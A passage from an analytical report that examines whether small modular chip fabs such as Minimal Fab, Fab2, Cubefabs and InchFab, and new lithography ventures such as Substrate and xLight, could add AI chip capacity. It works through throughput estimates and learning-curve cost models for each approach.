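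Kyowa lists more than 1,000 types of sensor in its catalogue and gets about ten sensors from a half-inch wafer, so it can make a few of one type and then switch to another. Satellite builders are another plausible market, because they buy few chips and pay from about a million to tens of millions of yen for each. These customers need, or can at least accept, features of a micrometre or more.

### How many lines would match a large fab

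Hara hoped Minimal Fab would grow beyond a niche. He told Nanoindustry that a company could add lines to expand capacity almost without limit, up to mass production. The system's developers predicted that half-inch and 300-millimetre wafers would eventually each have about half the market.

He also claimed that one line can process about 10,000 wafers a week. This appears to assume that the line finishes a wafer every minute, day and night, since a week has 10,080 minutes. A half-inch wafer has an area of 123 square millimetres, 1/576 of the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Ten thousand of them a week therefore have the same area as about 17 standard wafers a week, or 75 a month. About 270 lines would be needed to match the wafer area of one standard module that processes 20,000 wafers a month.

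The true number would be much higher, because the tools take longer than a minute. At a trade show in 2013, Hara (原) and colleagues put seven wafers through 30 steps to make simple transistors. They report an average of 10 hours and 25 minutes per wafer, 60% of which was processing, or 12.5 minutes per step. Those were early tools, but in a more recent lithography demonstration, coating, exposing and developing one wafer on three tools still took 15 to 20 minutes, or five to seven minutes per tool.

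A line's output also depends on how many steps each wafer needs. A line can finish a wafer every minute only if it has enough tools to work on every step at once. Suppose a line has 50 tools that run nonstop, each taking 12.5 minutes per step. Together they perform 172,800 steps a month. That is enough for 5,760 half-inch wafers at 30 steps each, but only 173 at 1,000 steps each, which is about the minimum for a leading-edge chip.

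| | Claimed rate | 50 tools, 30 steps per wafer | 50 tools, 1,000 steps per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per line, in 300-millimetre equivalents a month | 75 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Lines needed to match 20,000 wafers a month | 270 | 2,000 | 67,000 |
| Total price at $5.8 million per line | $1.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $390 billion |
| Price per monthly wafer of capacity | $77,000 | $580,000 | $19 million |

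For 30-step devices, Minimal Fab would cost less than the $1.25 million to $1.75 million per monthly wafer of a leading-edge module. But older fabs that make similarly simple chips are a fairer comparison, and they are far cheaper. The table probably also understates Minimal Fab's cost, because it assumes the starting price covers 50 tools. An American MEMS company interviewed for METI's survey assumed $500,000 per tool, which would put a 50-tool line at $25 million, more than four times the price in the table.

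If every step really took one minute, the 50-tool line would finish 12.5 times as many wafers. About 5,300 lines could then match a module's area, even with 1,000 steps per wafer. At $5.8 million each, they would cost about $31 billion, roughly the price of the module, but they still couldn't print the module's circuits.

All these figures compare only area, not how fine a pattern the lines can print. A near-maximum AI die has seven times the area of the half-inch wafer. The largest square die that fits on the wafer is 8.8 millimetres wide, and the practical limit is about 8 millimetres because resist doesn't coat the rim evenly. A designer could split a large processor into 13 or more dies of that size and connect them in the package, but Minimal Fab's features are far too coarse for such a processor, so matching a module's area wouldn't add AI chips.

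Minimal Fab has a short cycle time. Its developers made transistors in ten and a half hours that they say would take about a month on a conventional prototype line. At the same pace, a 1,000-step process would take about two weeks, compared with months in a leading-edge fab, but this estimate extrapolates from a very simple device. Much of the speed comes from having few wafers in the queue. The short cycle time mainly helps engineers who want to test an idea quickly.

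### Use in 2025 and 2026

Minimal Fab's commercial use has remained small. The survey METI published in 2021 found that the toolmakers' sales plans had not worked out as expected. Yokogawa's laboratory had 25 tools and nine engineers but did only about 20 prototype jobs a year, each for a few hundred thousand to a few million yen. The jobs included pressure sensors, optical waveguides and radio filters.

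Potential customers appeared to want a service more than a machine. A survey sent to 1,028 researchers got 122 replies, including 27 from people who already made prototypes or small batches with chipmaking processes. Of those 27, 63% wanted fewer than 50 pieces per order, and the most popular way to use Minimal Fab was to order prototypes from someone who owned one. The sample is small, and people with no interest in the system probably didn't reply.

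Hundred Semiconductors started in December 2022 to do this kind of work using AIST's technology. It makes prototypes under contract, and ARC Watching's *ミニマルファブによるチップレット開発が進むか* (2023) says it also planned to produce and sell devices. In late 2026, TechRadar's *Japan is packing chipmaking labs into trucks* described the company as still trying to bring the tools into small-volume production.

Companies with their own Minimal Fab line struggle to use it enough, and costs have to fall further before commercial use, according to NEDO's March 2026 leaflet *5G 無線通信技術を使った半導体製造工場の生産と品質管理手法の開発*. Operators are therefore moving tools to shared sites, where customers can monitor production remotely. Idle machines also make small conventional fabs expensive, and Minimal Fab's cheaper tools reduce the cost of idle time but don't eliminate it.

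Educational use is growing faster. *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* (Shen, 2024) reported that the Japanese government had chosen to revive the half-inch technology to train chip workers. Sasebo National College of Technology has four minimal fab tools and a year-long course. In March 2026 it opened a training centre meant to serve all 51 of Japan's national technical colleges.

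In November 2026 the Minimal Fab Promotion Organization, the industry association behind the system, announced mobileFab, a shipping container that a truck can take to schools. The container holds three tools, which coat, expose and develop a wafer, and the association planned to show it at SEMICON Japan in December. AIST makes the transistors in advance, and students use the container to print the wiring that connects them, then etch and test the circuit at their school. Head Topics' *コンテナ型小型半導体製造装置「モバイルファブ」の展示会を東京ビッグサイトで開催*, a summary of a Japanese press report, says the association hopes to start courses around April 2027. According to TechRadar, the association hasn't disclosed how many trucks there will be, what they cost or who will pay.

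### Indirect help for AI

Small fabs might still contribute to AI without making AI processors. Data centres also need power chips, which convert electricity to the voltages that processors use and can have much larger features than processors. Minimal Fab suits research on new materials for power chips, because some of these materials come only in small crystals. METI reports that a Russian company has made half-inch diamond wafers, and ARIM's seminar notice *ミニマルファブの最新動向* (2024) lists prototypes in diamond and gallium oxide. Both materials can withstand higher voltages than silicon. If one of them proved useful, companies would still need larger wafers to make chips from it in volume. Older fabs already make ordinary silicon power chips in far greater numbers than Minimal Fab could.

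The case for photonics, which carries data between chips as light, is similar. Yokogawa has made waveguides, and Hamamatsu Photonics took part in the NEDO project, which also made devices from III-V compounds, the materials used in most lasers for data links. Minimal Fab had no tool for growing the crystal layers, so the team used conventional equipment for that step. Quick prototypes could shorten the search for a good design, but data centres buy optical parts in volumes that would have to be made in another factory.

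Some experimental processors don't need fine features. METI reports that researchers at Nagoya University build superconducting logic circuits with lines as narrow as one micrometre. Each batch takes about a month on a shared AIST line, and the researchers hoped Minimal Fab could cut this to days. Their chips are 7 to 10 millimetres wide, so only the smaller ones would fit. Nobody had yet made these circuits on Minimal Fab, and the researchers worried that their metals would contaminate a line shared with other users. Even if it worked, it would speed up prototyping for a technology that is a long way from competing with current AI chips.

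Minimal Fab is poorly suited to making test chips for leading-edge fabs because its tools are too different from those in a large fab. A process that works on one has to be developed again for the other, which is why large fabs saw little use for it in their own research, according to METI. Packaging experiments transfer somewhat better, because they can use finished chips from any fab. AIST's *半導体の変種変量生産を実現するミニマルファブ* describes a line in southern Japan that adds fine wiring around such chips. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the surveyors that the tools could also make silicon bases for joining small dies. But the base under a current AI accelerator has to hold several large dies, so it won't fit on a half-inch wafer.

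Minimal Fab may be most useful in the next few years for training workers. Japan's electronics industry association estimates that the country's nine largest chipmakers will need about 43,000 workers over ten years, and TechRadar notes that TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it lacked skilled workers to install equipment. A new graduate at Kyowa learned the entire production process in one year on Minimal Fab, which would be hard to do in a large fab, where each engineer sees only a few steps. Students who learn on these tools still need training on leading-edge machines. The benefit would also shrink if the industry became highly automated, because a shortage of engineers would no longer slow construction much.

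## The case for many identical small fabs

Adding more Minimal Fab lines wouldn't produce AI chips. But numbering up has a longer history in other industries, and three American companies now sell or plan small fabs that use different machines.

### Economies of numbers

For decades, companies in transport, electricity and raw materials cut costs by building bigger ships and plants. Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013) argued in *Small Modular Infrastructure* that a company could now save as much by building many small units instead. They wrote about infrastructure in general, not about fabs.

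A large plant usually costs less to build per unit of output than a small one because it needs less material and design work. A company that makes hundreds of copies of a small plant saves money because its workers get faster, its engineers fix recurring faults, and it can afford special equipment for making the parts. Dahlgren and colleagues found that these learning effects generally match the savings from size.

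They next examined labour, using American power generation as a case study. A big power station doesn't need many more operators than a small one, so it spends less on labour for each unit of electricity. They identified this as the main operating advantage of size, and argued that cheap automation can eliminate it. If sensors and software run the equipment, each small unit doesn't need its own crew.

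Small units are also more flexible. The owner can put them close to customers, switch some off when demand falls, and stop adding them if a forecast proves wrong. The first unit can earn money while the rest are still under construction. Small units give engineers more chances to improve the design. If a small plant takes one year to build and a large one takes four, a builder of small plants can apply the lessons of a finished project four times as often.

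*Building small* (2012), Columbia Business School's summary of the research, names small nuclear reactors, chlorine plants, biomass energy and data centres as industries where the shift had begun. Its main precedent is the supercomputer. Manufacturers built ever more powerful specialised machines until the mid-1990s, when it became cheaper to use the mass-produced processors and memory of personal computers.

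This is good evidence for mass-producing components, but weaker evidence for small facilities. Supercomputer builders put thousands of cheap processors into one large machine in one building. Data centre buildings have also become enormous, even though the servers inside them are small and nearly identical.

### How fast costs have to fall

A common rule of thumb in process engineering is that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. The cost per unit of capacity then falls as the plant grows:

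cost per unit of capacity = a × capacity^(−0.4)

Here a is a constant. Since 2^(−0.4) is 0.76, each doubling of size cuts the cost per unit of capacity by 24%.

Learning follows a similar formula, with the number of units built so far in place of capacity:

cost of the nth unit = c × n^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the builder learns. The learning rate is the percentage by which the unit cost falls each time the total number built doubles. Numbering up matches the savings from size only if b is also 0.4, which means a learning rate of 24%.

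Even at that rate, someone has to pay for the expensive early units. A large plant with a hundred times the capacity of a small one costs 15.8 times as much as the first small unit, because 100^0.6 is 15.8. The first hundred small units together cost 25.4 times as much as the first one, or 60% more than the large plant. The next hundred together cost only 13.6 times as much as the first small unit, which is less than a second large plant if it costs the same as the first.

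Lower learning rates make the comparison much worse for small units:

| Learning rate | Cost of the first 100 small units, compared with one large plant | Small units needed before the latest is as cheap per unit of capacity as the large plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 times | Never |
| 5% | 4.8 times | About 65 billion |
| 10% | 3.7 times | About 180,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 times | About 300 |
| 24% | 1.6 times | 100 |

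The exponent of 0.6 is an average, and some plants gain far more from size. Alva Energy's *Nuclear Engineering and Design publishes Alva's research on the construction economics* compares two related reactor designs, the AP600 and the larger AP1000. In the company's model, the AP1000 costs 11% more but produces almost 80% more power, so its cost per unit of power is 38% lower. A smaller reactor doesn't need proportionally less foundation and site work, and some of its rooms still have to be large enough for people to enter.

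How much a larger fab saves depends on the sizes compared. In the earlier example of a fab with 50 rarely used types of machine, each doubling in size cuts the cost per wafer by 29% between 2,000 and 20,000 wafers a month, but by less than 3% between 20,000 and 100,000.

A company that copies 20,000-wafer modules therefore needs to learn very little to keep up with a single giant fab, which fits what TSMC already does. A company that copies 2,000-wafer fabs would have to learn much more. At a learning rate of 20%, roughly its 32nd fab would match the cost per wafer of a 20,000-wafer module. At 10%, it would have to build about 1,600 fabs, which together would produce more than twice TSMC's current output.

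### Solar panels and nuclear plants

Solar panels are the usual example of a product that gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Their price has fallen by roughly 20% for each doubling of cumulative production over more than four decades. Some of that decline came from bigger panels and bigger panel factories, so repetition alone probably lowered the price by less than 20% per doubling. The panels are small and nearly identical, but the factories that make them have kept growing. Solar power is therefore better evidence for mass-producing a small product than for building small factories.

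Nuclear plants have done much worse. M. V. Ramana, a physicist and critic of small reactors, told Canadian members of parliament that the average cost of a plant rose in France and the United States as each country built more. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he called learning rates of even 5 to 10% "extremely optimistic". He accepted that costs had fallen slightly in a few places where the same company built several reactors.

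Supporters of small reactors interpret the same history differently. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right-Sizing Reactors* (2026) blames delays and overruns on large, individually designed plants. It predicts that factory-made reactors will need less work on site and improve faster from one unit to the next. The Alliance is an advocacy group, and its prediction rests on modelling. But the report acknowledges that South Korea and China cut the cost of large reactors by standardising the design and building at a steady pace.

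The Korean and Chinese reactors suggest that repetition can reduce costs even when the units are large. TSMC's repeated modules look similar to these reactors. A fab shipped from a factory in containers would in principle be closer to a solar panel, but companies have probably sold too few of these fabs so far for anyone to measure a learning rate.

### What carries over to chip fabs

A large fab already consists of hundreds of separate machines in one building, and the companies that make those machines learn from every one they build. ASML learns as much from building 34 scanners for one fab as from building one for each of 34 fabs. Splitting a gigafab into small fabs with the same machines therefore creates new learning only in the buildings and their services.

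That learning wouldn't cut costs enough. In TSMC's application for tax relief on a possible Texas fab, buildings and other real property made up 38% of the cost. Suppose factory-made buildings became 20% cheaper with each doubling of the number built, while machine prices stayed the same. The 32nd fab would then cost about a quarter less than the first, but in the example above, a 2,000-wafer fab has to become two-thirds cheaper to match a 20,000-wafer one.

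The most important machines also sell in very small numbers. At its 2025 rate of 48 EUV scanners a year, ASML would take 21 years to build 1,024 units of a new model, which is ten doublings from the first unit. Chipmakers introduce a new process every few years, changing some of the machines and many of the steps. A company building copies of a small leading-edge fab would therefore have only a few years to build and learn before its design fell behind.

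Labour matters much less in a fab than in the power stations that Dahlgren and colleagues studied. Assuming each of the 3,000 employees at TSMC's first Arizona fab costs $150,000 a year, labour costs $450 million a year. A $25 billion to $35 billion module costs $5 billion to $7 billion a year when spread over five years, so labour adds only 6 to 9%. Intel's larger Arizona fab also needs as many workers per wafer as TSMC's, so at least among fabs of this size, larger ones have little labour advantage for automation to remove.

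Automation could help more by making the machines cheaper and more plentiful. Much of a scanner's price pays for the work of skilled people at ASML and its suppliers. If AI systems and robots did that work, tool makers might build thousands of scanners a year. But large fabs would use those scanners too, so small fabs would have an advantage only where factory-made buildings saved time or where a large site couldn't get enough power, water or land.

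The case for numbering up is much stronger if the machines are small, cheap and numerous. A company would then learn from every machine as well as every building, and it wouldn't have to buy large machines that sit idle in a small fab. This requires replacing equipment that the industry has refined for decades, and the three American companies differ in how much of it they are trying to replace.

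### Fab2

Fab2 takes the idea of identical small fabs the furthest. Sam Zeloof, who made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, and processor designer Jim Keller founded it as Atomic Semi in October 2022. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reported its new name and its move to Texas. The company designs every tool itself, down to the pumps, valves and gas lines. It plans to build the parts into tools, combine the tools into complete fabs, and mass-produce the fabs at a 30,000-square-foot site in Lockhart that it calls a "fab fab".

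Fab2 makes its own tools, so each fab it builds gives Fab2, rather than outside suppliers, more experience with every tool inside. It also doesn't have to wait for a scanner from ASML. But it has to develop dozens of kinds of machine with a small staff. Tom's Hardware cites about 84 employees in May 2026, and Built In's *Fab2* lists 105.

Fab2 draws its patterns with an electron beam, which needs no photomask but writes slowly. Keller favours a small scale, according to a paraphrase by SemiWiki forum user Xebec, because conventional machines have to move about 50 kilograms at very high speed to process 300-millimetre wafers, while Fab2's would print much smaller pieces. A lighter moving part needs less force and less structure around it, which should make the machine cheaper, but it doesn't make the beam write faster.

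Little public information is available about the company's funding. eeNews Europe's *Garage chipmaker forms startup with processor veteran*, relaying a TechCrunch report, described talks with the OpenAI Startup Fund about a $15 million investment at a $100 million valuation. Tom's Hardware later reported that the company had raised the $15 million in 2023. A staff of 100 could easily cost that much each year, so Fab2 has probably raised more since then.

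Zeloof's garage chips remain the best-known demonstration of the idea. They had features of roughly 300 nanometres, and eeNews Europe reports that his equipment could make chips with more than 1,000 transistors, about as many as JAXA's Minimal Fab circuit. Fab2 says its fabs will produce prototypes in hours, but mass production of the fabs is still only planned. Tom's Hardware gives no price or delivery time for a fab, and considers the approach suitable only for prototypes and small production runs because the beam is slow.

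### Cubefabs

Nanotronics, a New York company founded in 2010, began by making microscopes that find defects in chips. Its Cubefab is a small fab that arrives in prefabricated pieces. Architizer's *Nanotronics Cubefabs* describes a central building of 8,500 square feet for administration and services, surrounded by one to four fabs of 19,000 square feet each. Harper's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs* reports that each fab has two cleanrooms of 172 square metres and that the pieces fit on a flatbed truck.

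In *The CEO building the 'Ikea of factories' wants to democratize semiconductor production*, Varanasi (2025) reports that Matthew Putman, chief executive of Nanotronics, wants to let any region make the chips it needs. According to a summary of her article on the Russian news site MForum.ru (2025), a Cubefab would cost $30 million to $40 million and take less than a year to set up, and the project had attracted $182 million of investment. Nanotronics planned to open the first one in New York within 18 months, by about the end of 2026.

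The price is about a thousandth of a leading-edge module's, but it is hard to interpret because neither MForum.ru nor Harper gives a capacity in wafers. The staffing figures are also odd for a design that relies on automation. One fab needs 37 people, but a site with four would employ 180, or 45 per fab. If both figures count the same kinds of job, adding fabs doesn't reduce the number of staff per fab.

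Nanotronics focuses mainly on inspection and control. Its instruments check wafers throughout the production line, and its software adjusts the process immediately, so engineers don't have to wait for defects to appear at the end. The software costs between $400,000 and $3 million, depending on how much data it handles. Correcting problems early could partly make up for a weakness of small fabs, which have few wafers to spare for experiments. But large fabs can use the same method. CubeFabs' *The Factories of the Future are Here* claims that Nanotronics' inspection system helped one major customer reduce its fab space by a third.

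The company calls Cubefabs "operational technology" and offers gallium oxide, a promising but difficult material for power chips, as proof. The company's article cites only its own slide deck and gives no yield or output figures. Success with gallium oxide would also be weak evidence that Cubefabs could make processors, because power switches have far fewer and larger features. Harper notes that Cubefabs won't make CPUs or GPUs "anytime soon", and MForum.ru doubts that any small fab could keep an EUV scanner busy enough to pay for it.

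A Cubefab could still help data centres by supplying power switches. If Nanotronics delivers a Cubefab in less than a year, it will have shown that a company can build the shell and utilities of a simple fab quickly. But it will not have tested how long it takes to install a thousand-step process and bring it to a good yield.

### InchFab

InchFab has the most commercial experience of the three. Mitchell Hsing and other engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started it to make small tools for small wafers. According to ISES's *InchFab*, the company runs a foundry service for customers in medicine, aerospace, defence and photonics, and in 2025 it also began selling complete fabs. Draper's *InchFab* lists it among the investment firm's companies without giving the amount invested.

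The stated price has risen as the product has changed. In 2020, InchFab put the total cost of a set of tools for two-inch wafers at less than $1 million. ISIG's *Mitchell Hsing, Ph.D* gives $1 million to $10 million for a fab, with delivery in as little as six months. An abstract for one of Hsing's talks, published by the industry association SEMI, gives $5 million to $10 million for a full line that takes up about 100 square metres. By May 2026, the figure in TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* was $5 million to $15 million.

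InchFab has also increased its wafer size, from one inch to two and then four. Hsing told interviewers that the company started with one-inch wafers because a standard lithography field is about that size. Hardly anyone sells them, so the company had to cut them by hand from larger ones. He said small process chambers have some technical advantages because their pumps, valves and gas controls manage less volume and the etching plasma is easier to keep stable.

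Hsing thinks cost depends more on the tools' purchase price and how busy they are than on wafer size, so small wafers need not be expensive. He says InchFab can often compete on price with foundries that use eight-inch wafers, but this is his own claim and it concerns specialised industrial and aerospace parts. Many orders for these parts are small, so a large foundry has to spread its setup costs over very few wafers.

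A study of InchFab's line gives some support to his point about busy tools. *A Case Study for Modeling the Economics of Foundry Operations* (Nietner, Gould and Nill, 2023) used optimisation software to model two processes for making MEMS devices, which used 21 tools in total and shared 14 of them. The software first found the number of tools and the production rate that made one product cheapest. It then kept the number of tools fixed and calculated how much of the other product to add.

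In the model, adding a second product lowered the average cost per wafer because it used time when tools would otherwise have been idle, but it made output of the original product less regular. The bottleneck was deep etching, which cuts tall, narrow shapes into silicon. Gould works for InchFab, and the team estimated processing times from design data, so the study isn't an independent measurement of what the line can do. It also deals only with filling one line and doesn't test whether a hundred lines would be cheaper than a large fab.

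If InchFab's tools could run a leading-edge process, matching a 20,000-wafer module might cost roughly $25 billion, the low end of the price of the module itself. This estimate assumes that a $10 million line has 21 tools, each taking 12.5 minutes per step for one four-inch wafer, the average pace of the early Minimal Fab tools. If each wafer needs 1,000 steps, a line running nonstop would finish about 73 wafers a month, equal in area to eight standard wafers, so matching the module would take about 2,500 lines. The same calculation gave $390 billion for Minimal Fab, mainly because its wafers are so much smaller.

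If learning cut the price of a line by 10% with each doubling of the number built, the 2,500 lines would cost about $9 billion in total. At 20%, they would cost about $3 billion. These estimates leave out breakdowns, buildings and staff, and a real leading-edge process would need many more than 21 tools. The estimates also assume that the line can print the circuits, which it can't. Hsing describes lithography as InchFab's main limitation, in both speed and feature size, and adding more lines would make up only for the lack of speed.

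## The case for replacing today's lithography

Minimal Fab, Fab2 and InchFab all lack a machine that can print leading-edge patterns at a useful speed, and several other companies are trying to build one. These companies argue that advanced fabs are few and expensive largely because of their lithography, and that a cheaper machine would let more companies build such fabs. A cheaper machine could cut the cost of every wafer and still leave small fabs uncompetitive, so fabs wouldn't necessarily become smaller, although some supporters expect them to.

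### How an EUV scanner works

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Each droplet becomes a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. One mirror collects the light and others direct it onto the photomask, a patterned mirror. A final set of mirrors projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections.

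The mask and the wafer move during each exposure, so a narrow band of light sweeps across the field. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reports that the mask in ASML's newest scanners accelerates at about 32 g, which lets the scanners expose more than 200 wafers an hour.

The finest line that a scanner can print depends on the wavelength and the optics:

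line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the last mirror focuses on the wafer. The factor k depends on the mask, the lighting and the resist. A standard EUV scanner has an NA of 0.33. With k at 0.34, it prints lines about 14 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same width. ASML's newer "high-NA" scanner has an NA of 0.55, which reduces the width to about 8 nanometres.

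If a pattern is too dense for one exposure, the fab uses multi-patterning, which splits the pattern across two or more exposures and adds deposition and etching steps between them. A shorter wavelength could make one exposure enough, even with a lower numerical aperture (NA). Light with a wavelength of 4 nanometres could print 12-nanometre lines with an NA of only 0.11.

### Price and supply of scanners

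A standard EUV scanner costs around $235 million and a high-NA one around $380 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. Chipmakers still find them profitable. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), estimates that one scanner can support more than $650 million of finished wafers a year. At the 3,000 wafer starts a month in the earlier example, that would imply a price of about $18,000 per wafer. An idle scanner would then cost its owner almost $1.8 million a day in lost sales, a strong reason to put it in a fab large enough to keep it busy.

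However, buying EUV scanners accounts for only about 4% of the price of a 2-nanometre wafer. A $235 million scanner that makes 75,000 exposures a month for five years costs $52 per exposure, or $1,300 for a wafer with 25 EUV layers, and PhoneArena puts the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. Lithography as a whole costs considerably more, because the fab also pays for masks, resist, power, maintenance, older scanners for the coarser layers, and the extra steps of multi-patterning.

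Supply is a better argument for a new machine. ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners in 2025. At 3,000 wafer starts a month each, they could support 144,000 a month, or about seven standard modules, if all of them went to logic. Memory makers buy some of them, so the actual number is lower. A second supplier with a different machine would add to this total even if wafers made on it cost no less.

### Why the industry dropped X-ray lithography

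Several of the proposed machines use X-rays, which have been an option for more than sixty years. Hutcheson (2025) recalls in *The Chip Insider* that his father printed lines one micrometre wide with X-rays in the early 1960s. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM used it to build chips in the 1990s, according to Patel and colleagues.

Early X-ray lithography systems couldn't shrink a pattern, because X-rays pass through a lens almost without bending and ordinary mirrors barely reflect them. Engineers shone the X-rays through a thin mask held just above the wafer. The mask therefore needed features as small as the chip's, whereas masks in ordinary scanners could have much larger ones. A bright, steady beam also required a very large particle accelerator.

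Chipmakers never had to solve these problems, because scanners using longer-wavelength ultraviolet light kept improving. When those scanners approached their limits, the industry chose 13.5-nanometre light, for which engineers could make mirrors that reflect well and shrink the pattern. Hutcheson classes this light as a soft X-ray and calls "EUV" a marketing term. By his count, it took 29 years to replace the older light in leading fabs. X-ray lithography has therefore partly succeeded, in the form that was easiest to focus, and new companies are proposing shorter wavelengths.

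### Substrate's machine

The best-known of them is Substrate, a San Francisco company founded in 2022. Its chief executive, James Proud, had no previous experience in the chip industry. Ludlow and King report in *Thiel-backed chip startup named Substrate is seeking to crack ASML's dominance* that the company had about 50 staff in October 2025 and had raised $100 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

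Substrate's light comes from a particle accelerator. Radio waves in a row of metal cavities push electrons to nearly the speed of light. The electrons pass between magnets that point in alternating directions, which makes them swerve from side to side and emit X-rays. Mirrors guide the X-rays to the wafer. The beam has to strike each mirror at a very shallow angle, or the mirror would absorb it.

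Accounts of the accelerator's size differ. heise online places it inside the lithography machine, Sacra describes a structure tens of metres long, and Patel and colleagues refer to a light source on the scale of an entire fab. Substrate hasn't disclosed the wavelength. It also doesn't mention masks, so Tom's Hardware speculated that the beam might draw directly on the wafer, which would be far too slow for mass production.

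The company has published two images of printed patterns and given SemiAnalysis some measurements:

| | Substrate's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the ends of two lines | 13 nm | About 25 nm for one exposure on a standard EUV scanner |
| Distance from one line to the next | 36 nm | About 28 nm for one exposure on a standard EUV scanner |
| Variation in feature width across a wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on ASML's NXE:3800E |
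| Overlay, the alignment error between layers | Up to 1.6 nm | About 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV scanners |
| Price of the machine | About $40 million | About $235 million, or $380 million for high-NA |

The small gap between line ends is the most impressive result. Such gaps are hard to print with existing scanners, and fabs often need an additional exposure or a special etching tool to make them. The lines are only 12 nanometres wide, but the spaces between them are 24 nanometres, so the pattern repeats every 36 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner can already pack lines more tightly, and Patel and colleagues put the target for coming processes at 20 to 22 nanometres. They add that the test pattern may not have been meant to show the tightest spacing possible. The figure for variation in width is smaller than chipmakers can normally measure, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how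 Substrate obtained it.

Outsiders have been able to check very little. Reuters couldn't independently verify the images, according to Particle News' *Substrate touts X-ray lithography breakthrough*. SemiAnalysis, which has worked with Substrate since 2022, reported that its outside contacts considered the machine genuine, though its technical analysis was written without access to confidential information. According to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*, the harshest criticism came from a single analyst, Fox Chapel Research, which attacked both the technology and the founders' record and likened the venture to a fraud. The images and the testimony about them make it likely that Substrate can print small patterns, but a chip factory needs much more.

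### Substrate's wafer price and its fab

Substrate claims that by 2030 it will make leading-edge wafers for about $10,000, instead of the $100,000 it forecasts they would otherwise cost by then. The target is two-thirds below today's $30,000.

Even a cut of that size looks too large for lithography alone to achieve. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5-nanometre-class process with the assumptions most favourable to Substrate, including less multi-patterning, and found a saving of 25%. They expected a similar result for 2 nanometres. With the same percentage saving, a $30,000 wafer would still cost $22,500. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Proud expects further savings from making more of the tools in-house. But the remaining costs come from deposition, etching, inspection and cleaning, where Substrate has shown no comparable advance.

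Proud also plans to keep the machines for his own fabs rather than sell them to other chipmakers. A reasonable argument for this is that established fabs avoid changing a process that works, while a new company can design its process around a new machine. Patel and colleagues point out that many established fabs still light their lithography areas in yellow, although the resist no longer requires it. But a new company also has to develop everything TSMC already has, and Proud has said the business might eventually need "tens, maybe even hundreds of billions of dollars", according to TechSpot.

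Substrate's first plant would be large. A Substrate subsidiary applied for tax relief on a $10 billion project in Bryan, Texas, with 3 million square feet of space and 2,000 employees, according to Community Impact's *Aviation, semiconductor manufacturers apply for Texas property tax breaks* (2024). Its floor area would be more than 150 times that of a Cubefab. In April 2026, Construction Dive reported that Substrate was still assessing sites in several parts of the country and that the Texas plan depended on financing and government incentives.

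The company's dates also conflict. Proud has aimed for production in 2028, but according to CoStar's *California firm seeks tax breaks to build semiconductor plant in Texas*, the state filing has construction continuing through that year and the plant opening in 2030. In the best case that Patel and colleagues could imagine in October 2025, Substrate would spend two years maturing the process, customers would spend one designing chips, and the ramp would take another, which would put volume production in late 2029. In spring 2026, experts cited in 莊's *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影* thought Substrate would need at least five more years.

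### New light sources for scanners

xLight, a Californian company chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to keep ASML's scanner and replace the tin. It is developing a free-electron laser, in which electrons from an accelerator pass through a long row of alternating magnets. The light they emit pushes the electrons into tight bunches, and the bunches then emit in step with one another, which makes the beam far brighter.

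A brighter source could raise output by letting the scanner expose each field in less time, or by letting it use more light per field, which would reduce random defects. If a fab's 35 scanners could expose 20% more wafers, the fab would gain as much lithography capacity as seven more scanners would provide. It would still need more etching and deposition machines to use that capacity, but it wouldn't have to wait for ASML to build more scanners. Patel and colleagues expect only a modest improvement, because the speed of the moving stages and the heating of the mirrors would soon limit the scanner.

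xLight also claims that it can reach wavelengths as short as 2 nanometres, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. A current scanner couldn't use that light, since the coatings on its mirrors reflect well only near 13.5 nanometres. The shorter wavelengths would require new optics, masks and resist, which are the same things that Substrate has to develop.

In October 2025 xLight was still building its first working prototype and had not exposed a wafer. By June 2026 it was in talks to raise $350 million. Of the companies described here, it has the shortest route to adding AI chips, because if its technology works, it would speed up scanners already used in a working process.

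Inversion Semiconductor, another American company, wants to shrink the accelerator. A powerful, very short laser pulse passes through a plasma and leaves a wave behind it, like a boat's wake. Electrons riding this wave can gain as much energy in a few centimetres as in many metres of metal cavities. In principle, each scanner could then have its own accelerator.

The difficulty is average power. Many of the most powerful research lasers fire about once a second, while a tin source flashes tens of thousands of times a second. A scanner also needs every pulse to be nearly the same, or some fields will receive too much light. Inversion says its platform could offer shorter wavelengths, higher throughput and denser chips than EUV (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*), but the system is still in development.

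### Nanoimprint

A nanoimprint machine places tiny drops of liquid resist on the wafer and presses a patterned mould into them. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist through the transparent mould, which the machine then peels away. The mould sets the width of the lines, so the machine doesn't need precise mirrors, and the light can have a long wavelength and come from a cheap lamp.

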